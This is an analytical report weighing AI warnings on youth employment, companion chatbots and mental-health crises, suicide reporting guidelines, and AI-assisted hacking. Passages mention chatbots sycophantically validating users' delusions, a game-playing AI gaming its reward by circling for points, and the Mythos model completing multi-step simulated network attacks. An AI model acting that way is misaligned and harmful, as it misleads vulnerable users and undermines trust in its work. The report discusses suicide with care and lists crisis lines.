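The strongest evidence of a problem comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used them to compare employment before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It sorted occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could in principle help with. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, according to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent up to June 2026, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed occupations.

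Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. The August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, put their employment in highly exposed occupations 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of young people in other occupations, up from a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The table sets employment in November 2022 at 100.

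| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the most exposed two-fifths | 100 | about 89 |
| In the least exposed three-fifths | 100 | about 110 |

The gap of 19 per cent comes from dividing 89 by 110. Employment in the exposed group fell by 11 per cent, so a journalist who wrote that AI had eliminated 19 per cent of young people's jobs would overstate the fall and assume its cause. The gap can also widen without any overall loss of jobs. If ten young workers move from a group of 100 in exposed occupations to a group of 100 in other occupations, everybody still has a job, but the groups now number 90 and 110 and the gap is 18 per cent.

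The decline seems to come mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, since they are not dismissing more of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology companies and computer occupations. These details fit with AI being the cause. Rising interest rates, the most common rival explanation, can't easily account for a gap that kept growing long after rates peaked.

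Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their results descriptive. The gap shrinks when they take education into account, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In the 2025 version, they compared workers within the same firm, so that a company cutting all its staff would not distort the result, and found a relative decline of 16 per cent. With the newer data, estimates of this kind also show a relative decline but depend more on the exact method. They say they can't yet tell how much of the pattern AI caused.

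Other researchers using different data have found much the same age pattern. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis, *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found that employment fell with AI exposure only among younger workers, and that the effect on total unemployment was slight. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, cites other studies that found less hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

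### Why other studies find little effect

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the occupational mix, the share of all workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in the most exposed occupations should be shrinking. The lab's researchers reported for Brookings that the mix had been broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The lab's 14 October 2026 analysis still found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

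This method would reveal a collapse in office work but could easily miss the pattern in the payroll data. Suppose 8 of every 100 workers in an occupation are young. If their number falls by 19 per cent, the occupation loses one or two workers per hundred, whom employers can replace with older people. The occupational mix would look the same even though entry-level jobs had become harder to get. Yale's finding is therefore good evidence against mass displacement, but only weak evidence about how graduates are faring.

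Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, came closer to measuring the effect of AI itself because they knew who used it. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared trends for chatbot users with those for similar non-users. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. They found no change even among people who used chatbots every day.

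Employment of early-career workers fell in several of these occupations in Denmark, as it had in America, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The early-career share of jobs dropped by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8 per cent. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbot adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of that, less than a quarter. They suggest that the wider economy may be responsible, or that employers may have frozen hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. If the second explanation is right, forecasts of job losses may have reduced hiring of young people.

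The Danish records end in December 2024, before companies could hand long tasks to AI agents. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models* (2025), put the average time saved at 3 per cent, which gave employers little reason to cut staff. The design would also miss harm that spreads beyond the firms using AI. A translation agency that loses its customers to chatbots, for example, may cut staff without adopting AI itself. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were small, since 99.5 per cent of workers who didn't use chatbots said AI had not affected their pay. But they surveyed people who had jobs, so their figure leaves out graduates who had not been hired.

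Two studies from September 2026 looked at graduates directly and seem to disagree. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the class of 2026 might face the highest graduate unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with the US government's monthly household survey. They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August with those in the previous four summers, because unemployment in this group always rises in summer. They found no spike in 2026. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate still showed no statistically significant rise.

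The US Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) examines graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI. Their initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Such losses can occur even if the graduate unemployment rate doesn't rise. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed, but she earns much less than she expected. An average for all graduates will also understate any harm to those in a few subjects.

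Findings on unemployment by occupation conflict in a similar way. In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate. In November, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reported that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. Kaymak measured exposure by what AI can do and McCrory by what people use it for, and the two measures can rank occupations differently. If AI were the cause, we would expect unemployment to rise most where people use AI most, so McCrory's result is some reason to doubt that it is. But he also accepts that employers have been hiring fewer young people in exposed roles.

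Kaymak found that people in exposed occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs faster than before. In the Richmond Fed paper *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found that the chance of finding a job had fallen most for people in exposed occupations who had a record of steady work. But this group is small, and workers in less exposed occupations accounted for about half of the overall decline since mid-2023. Borovičková and Macaluso describe AI exposure as an important but not dominant factor.

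American statistics normally classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job. Graduates who have never had a job therefore have no occupation in the data, and comparisons between occupations exposed to AI and those that aren't leave them out. These comparisons also can't show an effect that is the same in every occupation. If AI reduced hiring by 2 per cent everywhere, the gap between the two groups would not change.

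The evidence makes it likely that young people in exposed occupations are having a harder time, and fairly likely that AI is part of the reason. It gives little support to the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment. Anyone who says AI has had no effect on jobs also goes beyond the evidence, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did when he called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense".

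### The cost of being wrong

Students who believe an exaggerated forecast may give up a career they would have liked. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports that enrolment in computer science has fallen since 2022. Forecasts like Amodei's may have contributed, but students can also see that software companies are hiring fewer beginners. Those who avoided computer science will have chosen well if the weak hiring lasts, but if it is temporary, some of them will have made the same mistake as those who avoided radiology.

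Employers can also use the forecasts as an excuse for layoffs. They cited AI for nearly 55,000 American job cuts in 2025, according to figures in the Miami Herald. The investor Marc Andreessen calls AI a convenient scapegoat and argues that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs companies were cutting. A company that hired too many people has an obvious reason to blame new technology instead of bad management. Workers who believe that explanation may retrain unnecessarily.

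The count could be too low as well as too high, because it relies on what employers choose to announce and leaves out jobs they never advertise. Either way, it is small compared with the roughly 20 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary year. Axios listed job cuts at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike as signs that big companies were pulling back, but CrowdStrike was the only one it quoted as blaming AI.

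If Amodei is right and governments ignore him, millions of people will lose their incomes before help is ready. Retraining programmes take years to set up, and legislators take time to agree on new benefits. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced "We Must Act Now", a call to prepare from sixteen Nobel laureates and other economists and AI researchers.

Overstating and understating job losses do different amounts of harm, and the difference depends on how people act on the warning. A benefit that pays out only when people lose their jobs costs little if they keep them, so a government could sensibly design one even if it thought Amodei was probably wrong. Most of what Amodei has proposed would cost fairly little if he is wrong. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, however, would have done great harm if his forecast was wrong, because a country can't recover the lost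 years of training.

Some preparation would be useful even if unemployment never rises much. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment but expects it to push many workers through costly and unpleasant job changes. Help would also have to reach the people being harmed, who so far seem to be graduates unable to get a first job. Unemployment benefit in the United States generally goes to people who have lost a job, and wage insurance tops up the pay of people who have had to take a worse one, so neither does much for these graduates.

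### Whether Amodei should have warned so early

Amodei argues that the people who build a technology have a duty to be honest about where it is going. He told Axios that workers would be "already a little bit better off if we just managed to successfully warn people", and that sceptics should consider what happens if the warning is right. By the time the unemployment rate provided clear evidence, people would already have lost their jobs. The payroll data give his argument some support, since he spoke three months before Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published their findings about young workers.

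Axios summarised critics as saying that he is "just hyping it up". Even if he is sincere, telling a company that AI can do the work of half its junior staff also gives it a reason to buy the AI. Axios noted that he gave the interview after a day on stage promoting what his new models could do.

He has also proposed a "token tax" of perhaps 3 per cent on AI companies' revenue, to be redistributed, which would cost Anthropic money. Axios wrote that this could raise trillions of dollars. To raise even $1 trillion, the tax would require about $33 trillion in AI revenue, roughly what the whole American economy produces in a year. The proposal is some evidence of good faith, but it carries little risk for Anthropic because Congress may never pass the tax.

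Commercial interest doesn't reliably push people towards alarm. Huang's company sells the chips that AI runs on, and he dismisses the danger. Anthropic employs both Amodei and McCrory, but McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year. He argued that complex work still depends on people to direct AI and catch its errors, and that there is no occupation on the Labor Department's list for which Claude handles every task. Radiologists kept their jobs for much the same reason, although agents that can finish a day's work alone are a harder test of his argument than software that reads X-rays. McCrory's forecast can be checked in July 2027, almost three years before the last date in Amodei's.

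## Warnings about chatbots and people in crisis

Companion chatbots are programs that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Their makers said far less in public about what these products might do to people in distress than Dario Amodei said about job losses, which he warned of before anyone could measure them. Most people learned of the danger from news reports and lawsuits, after users had died. The companies may therefore have understated the risk, depending on what they knew and what they told their customers.

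### What companies knew and said

Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters or create their own, opened to the public in 2022. The company calls itself an "entertainment platform" in court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its chat pages reminded users that everything the characters said was made up. This reminder addressed accuracy, but it did not warn parents that a lonely teenager might grow dependent on a character, or that the character might respond badly in a crisis.

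In October 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general made a more serious charge, telling a court that the company had marketed its product as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). If that is true, the company deliberately understated the risk. But the states made the allegation in a notice reserving their right to object to a sale, and proving it would take evidence of what the company's staff knew and when.

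In March 2023 Euronews reported that a man had ended his life after conversations with a chatbot. That August, according to Futurism, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard predicted that chatbots could reinforce delusions. Both were public before February 2024, when Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after months of using Character.AI.

One reported death and one psychiatrist's hypothesis were enough to justify a warning under the cost-loss rule because a warning is cheap, even though this evidence could not show how common such harm was. If a prominent notice with a crisis line number cost $100,000 and the company counted a death as a $10 million loss, a more than 1 per cent chance of preventing one death among millions of users would make the notice worth adding.

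OpenAI's position was different, because it sold ChatGPT as a general assistant. It says it had long tested how its models respond to users who mention suicide or self-harm. But it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests only in October 2025, when it published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. Until then it had little basis for warning or reassuring the public about those problems.

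### From the first lawsuits to a bankruptcy

Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in October 2024, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to his death. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, without deciding whether her claims were true. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death.

*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites a November 2025 Guardian headline reporting that OpenAI blamed "misuse" of its technology. That may be a sound legal defence, but it is a weak public statement about risk, because a month earlier OpenAI had itself estimated that more than a million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning. A company that can predict such use should design for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later acknowledged that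 some users "may be in very fragile mental states", according to BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?*

Plaintiffs' lawyers also have reasons to choose strong words. One firm's press release announcing seven suits accused ChatGPT of acting as a "suicide coach"; the release is listed in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer from the non-profit Partnership on AI. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. These documents are evidence of what families allege. Diel, Torous and colleagues cautioned in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (August 2026) that such claims, which no court has ruled on, can't show what caused a death or how often such deaths happen.

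Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle lawsuits brought by several families, including one by Setzer's mother. The settlement ended her case without a finding on whether the chatbot had caused his death. Diel and colleagues report that the World Health Organization and the American Psychological Association have warned about using chatbots for mental health, and that several American states have passed laws restricting it.

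Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits were only part of the trouble. The company told the court that its product was costly to develop, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also points to its struggle to earn revenue. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence about how dangerous the chatbots were, since a product's safety doesn't determine whether it makes money.

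### A million people a week

OpenAI published its estimates on 27 October 2025, two months after the Raines sued. The table applies them to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, a figure from TechBriefly (2025).

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
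| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI calls the conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare". That fairly describes the percentages, but readers also need the number of people. Adding the rows together could count the same person more than once, because one person can appear in several rows. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 to get a yearly total could do the same, because a person may show signs week after week.

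The estimates come from software that scans conversations for warning signs, and OpenAI accepts some false positives so as not to miss too many real cases. When an event is rare, a few mistakes can distort the estimate a lot. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 users are really planning suicide. A filter that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 6 of the other 9,990 will flag 15 in total, or 0.15 per cent. It would be wrong about only 7 of the 10,000, but the estimate would be 1.2 million when the true number was 800,000. The estimates could also be too low, since some people hide their intentions.

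Even a perfect count of users in crisis could not show whether ChatGPT had caused their distress. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that about one person in seven worldwide met the criteria for a mental disorder in 2021. If ChatGPT's users matched the world population, about 114 million of them would have had a disorder. Many people in crisis would therefore appear in its conversations even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone's mental health.

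The count doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless either, because OpenAI would have published the same 0.15 per cent whether the chatbot had raised or lowered the number of people planning suicide. If it had raised the number by 10 per cent, about 110,000 of the 1.2 million would be planning suicide because of it. If it had lowered the number by 10 per cent, about 130,000 more people would have been planning suicide without it.

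To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to compare users over time with similar people who did not use the chatbot. Comparing users with the general population would not be enough, because lonely or unwell people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. OpenAI could also release a change to a randomly chosen half of its users first, then compare how often signs of crisis appeared between the two groups in the following weeks. That would measure the effect of the change, but not the effect of using a chatbot.

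The figures also leave out how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI said its latest update had cut undesirable responses about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65 per cent, but gave no starting rate for ordinary use. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the new model behaved as intended 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent. OpenAI chose these tests because they were hard, so it would probably be an exaggeration to apply the remaining 9 per cent to 1.2 million people and report 108,000 bad experiences a week. Only OpenAI has the data to make a better estimate.

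### Reports of "AI psychosis"

In 2025, newspapers described people who had become consumed by false beliefs while talking to chatbots, and the phrase "AI psychosis" became popular. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that it is not a recognised diagnosis. Many of the reports mention only delusions, which are fixed beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence, while psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) therefore uses the term "AI delusions", which implies less about how ill people are.

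There is good evidence for part of the suspected mechanism. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users. In a study published in Science, AI systems endorsed users' behaviour 49 per cent more often than people did, according to BGR. Psychiatric News reports a 2026 study in which ChatGPT often responded inappropriately to messages that suggested psychosis. Such tests can't show how a chatbot's replies affect the person reading them.

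Østergaard's group searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions. In Aarhus University's *New research*, the researchers say the study does not show that chatbot use directly caused the harm. They also found patients using chatbots in ways that might help, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

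Thirty-eight patients in 54,000 is about one in 1,400, but the rate of harm among chatbot users can't be calculated because nobody knows how many of the patients used one. If a tenth did, the rate among them would be about one in 140. Østergaard thinks the 38 are the "tip of the iceberg", since doctors record only what they notice. He may be right, but some of these patients might have deteriorated anyway, and he accepts that part of the increase over time probably reflects greater awareness among staff.

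Some accounts of the study were less cautious than the study itself. The automatically generated entry in the OECD's incident database stated that chatbot use had "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". According to Fortune, Østergaard warned that chatbots "are designed to target those most vulnerable". In the university's statement, however, he describes chatbots' inherent tendency to validate users' beliefs, which could do harm without anyone intending it.

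In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports sent to a support group, about half from the people affected and half from relatives, partners or others. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 of the reports, and in half of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. The most common delusional theme was that the AI was conscious. About 17 per cent of all the reports mentioned a lost job, and four reports described a death by suicide.

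These are serious outcomes, but people chose to send in their stories because they believed a chatbot had done harm. The stories therefore can't show how common such harm is, whether by concluding that half of chatbot users become delusional or by dividing 185 by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users and calling the danger negligible. Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection". The findings help doctors know what to ask about and companies decide what to test.

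Most of the people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. Changes to ChatGPT may have contributed. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic, and it also gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between conversations. But the dates may also reflect when the support group began collecting reports, which was August 2025, when recent events were fresh and the subject was in the news. More people were also using chatbots, which could have led to more reports.

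In a survey of 1,003 young Americans, those at higher risk of psychosis used chatbots more intensively and reported more interactions related to delusions, according to The Savvy Gamer's summary. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't show whether heavy use worsened their symptoms, their symptoms led them to use chatbots heavily, or both happened in the same person.

The evidence as a whole makes it likely that chatbots have worsened some vulnerable people's mental health, but it doesn't support any estimate of how many. Østergaard's advice that people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder should be cautious is reasonable even without one, because caution is a small burden and a relapse can be devastating.

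### Evidence that chatbots help

People also turn to chatbots because they can't get other help. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than half of adults with a mental illness receive any treatment, even in rich countries, and that waits average more than three months. Surveys that Diel and colleagues reviewed found that 24 to 49 per cent of users had used chatbots for mental health. Most users in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* thought this helped, and few described bad experiences. But feeling helped doesn't prove that the chatbot made them better, since many people improve with time anyway.

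Randomised trials deal with that problem by giving the chatbot to some people and withholding it from others. The best-known one tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy. *The Digital Mirror* reports that the trial involved 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders, and that treatment lasted about a month. People who used Therabot improved more than people on a waiting list. This is good evidence that Therabot was better than waiting, but the trial didn't compare it with a human therapist or with ChatGPT.

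Kuta and colleagues did test ChatGPT, in a smaller trial with 147 people. Over three weeks, 44 used a therapy app, 60 talked with ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 did neither. On one depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved more than the third, by nearly half a standard deviation, a modest effect. They showed no significant benefit on a second depression measure or on measures of anxiety and wellbeing. The therapy app did not do significantly better than ChatGPT.

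The trial is some evidence that benefits carry over to a general chatbot, at least for mild problems. But participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so their hopes may have influenced the scores. Many did not complete all nine sessions, especially in the therapy app group. The researchers also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, so the trial had no patients like those in the Danish records.

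Trials this small can't rule out rare harm either. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents, but if ChatGPT caused a crisis in one user in a thousand, a group of 60 would have only about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one case. Among all ChatGPT users, the same rate would mean hundreds of thousands of people in crisis.

People also use chatbots differently outside trials. Diel and colleagues point out that studies of therapy chatbots typically involve clinical oversight or special safeguards, while most of the reported harm comes from people using general chatbots on their own. In Morrin and colleagues' reports, the median length of use was a year. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the danger can build up over days or weeks of conversation, which a test of single replies would miss.

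The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because a chatbot could slightly relieve low mood in many people and badly harm a few who are already unwell. A company understates the risk when it cites the trials to show that its general chatbot is safe. A campaigner who cites the deaths to show that chatbots can't help anyone also goes beyond the evidence.

### How reporters should cover these deaths

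Detailed and sensational news coverage of suicide can contribute to further deaths, which researchers call the Werther effect. Stories about people who came through a crisis can reduce the danger, which they call the Papageno effect. *Good News?* (Whitley and Careau, 2025) describes both effects as the reasons reporting guidelines exist. The guidelines therefore serve to protect readers as well as to keep reports accurate.

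*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* lists 14 common recommendations for reporters, including leaving out the method, avoiding sensational headlines, taking care when interviewing bereaved families, never reducing a death to a single cause, and saying where to find help. In the United States, anyone in crisis can call or text 988 at any hour, and in Britain and Ireland the charity Samaritans answers calls on 116 123.

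Other guidance deals with wording. WHO advises keeping suicide out of the main headline, according to *Applying language models for suicide prevention*. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's *Guidelines for Ethically Reporting on Suicide* tells journalists not to write that someone "committed" suicide, a word people use for crimes.

In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's death. The table shows whether the headlines and summaries of four reports of that lawsuit follow three of the recommendations. The reports are The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), Engadget's *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026), CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* and Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

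| Report | Keeps suicide out of the headline | Avoids "commit" | Presents the cause as an allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times | No | No | Yes |
| Engadget | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CBS News | No | Yes | Yes, in the summary |
| Law360 | No | Yes | Yes |

All four reports made clear that the link between the chatbot conversation and the death was the mother's allegation, which matters most for accuracy. Three used the word "suicide" in the headline. CBS News also opened its headline with a scene from the night of the death, which encourages readers to connect the conversation with the death before they learn that the connection is disputed. Four reports are too few to judge the press as a whole, but Engadget's headline shows that a journalist can report the story without putting "suicide" in the headline.

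The rule against attributing a suicide to a single cause is harder to follow when covering a wrongful death suit. AFSP says that suicide most often results from a mental health condition in combination with other risk factors, but the plaintiffs in such a suit argue that one company is responsible. A reporter who left out their argument would shield the company from scrutiny. The reporter would do better to attribute the claim to the plaintiffs, include the company's reply and explain that suicide rarely has one cause.

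### Searches for AI regulation

Stories about these deaths seem to have raised more public interest in regulation than warnings of extinction did. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked three times, when the press covered the Belgian man's death in spring 2023, Setzer's in October 2024 and Raine's in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, then rose along with the third peak.

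Neither the 2023 statement on extinction nor that year's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park had produced a comparable rise. Searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly in August 2025, but Trippenbach and colleagues think this was a side effect of the news about Raine.

The finding is suggestive, but the deaths may not be the whole explanation. The first two peaks in searches about suicide did not increase searches about regulation. Raine's parents were suing the maker of the most popular chatbot, and in the same week journalists were reporting on new political funds that opposed AI regulation. Google scales its charts to the highest point, so "near zero" means few searches compared with the peak, which could still be many. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, acknowledge that search data are volatile and don't predict lasting political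 action.

They recommend that campaigners use such stories "regardless of how common they may be", because vivid cases make a danger seem frequent, as the availability heuristic predicts. This may well draw attention to a real problem, but it also leaves people with a poor idea of the problem's size. In August 2025 the public had little information to correct that impression, because OpenAI did not publish its estimates until two months later.

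## Warnings that AI would make hacking easier

AI companies have warned about hacking early and repeatedly, whereas the makers of companion chatbots said little about the dangers of their products before people died. The companies usually give these hacking warnings while announcing a product that could do the harm, so critics accuse them of advertising. Whether such a warning came true and whether the speaker stood to gain from it are separate questions, and both help in judging it.

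### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of fairly coherent text, but published only a much smaller version of it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It conceded that other researchers could rebuild the model. It also reported that GPT-2 made errors, such as sometimes describing fires burning under water.

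The coverage omitted much of this caution. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, describes a flurry of articles about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", a phrase that appears nowhere in the announcement. Reddit users joked about the decision. The digital rights group EFF argued that it was risky to hint at dangers without backing them up, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model.

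OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the first version was 8 per cent of the full model's size and the second was about a quarter. When OpenAI published the full model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen only discussion of using it for spam and phishing. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half the size, so holding back the full model would have achieved little.

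The fear therefore seems to have been premature for this model. The staged release might have prevented some misuse, but other groups had published larger models since August and OpenAI still saw no widespread abuse. OpenAI was right about the kind of harm, though. By 2026 Iranian operatives were using ChatGPT to invent reporters and write fake news stories, two misuses on OpenAI's 2019 list. OpenAI stood to gain from the attention, and its announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

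### The quarrel over "appropriate fear"

Two people who signed that announcement, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. In October 2025, Clark published a speech called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who turn the light on AI, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

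Clark's evidence was more modest than his imagery. He cited tests in which Anthropic's newest model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool, and a 2016 experiment in which an AI playing a boat-racing game kept circling for points instead of finishing the race. He said AI was helping to write the code for its successors but was not yet improving itself. He gave no probability or date for any harm, and mentioned cyberweapons only in passing. He wanted the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models.

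David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle*. Regulatory capture means bending rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks was accusing Anthropic of frightening the government into adopting rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

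Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, answered the charge about motive by pointing out that Anthropic had backed a Californian law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety procedures. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. This is good evidence that Anthropic wasn't trying to crush start-ups, but the law could still give it an advantage over medium-sized rivals. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $500 million would lose 1 per cent of it, while Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, would lose 0.07 per cent.

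Neither man showed how much fear was appropriate. Axios said both sides might be hypocritical, since Sacks and his colleagues came from wealthy technology circles and Anthropic was raising billions to build the kind of AI it said it feared.

The two sides resumed their quarrel in August 2026, a month before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and by then they also had a particular model to argue about. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI. Amodei instead blamed a "crisis of trust" and said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

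### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave 11 large technology and finance organisations and more than 40 others access to the model so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It warned that without safeguards, such models could make cyberattacks "much more frequent and destructive".

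These claims were far easier to check than Clark's. Anthropic described several flaws that developers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a digital fingerprint of its findings, which would let outsiders confirm its claims later without helping attackers in the meantime.

Willison (2026), an independent software developer, did some of this checking in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He found the repair to the 27-year-old flaw in public records and confirmed the age of the surrounding code. He wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he thought Anthropic's caution was justified.

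He also quoted people who weren't selling AI models. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux operating system, said that AI-written security reports had recently changed from obvious junk to real findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on them. Both were describing AI tools in general, so their accounts are better evidence for the warning about hacking than for the claim that Mythos was far ahead of other models.

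### What outside testers and critics said

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports its tests of the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had it attack two simulated networks. One imitates a company's network, and the attack requires 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. The other includes industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports the results for a newer version a month later.

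| Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.6 (earlier model) | Mythos, April | Newer Mythos, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Never completed | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Industrial | Never completed | Never completed | 3 of 10 attempts |

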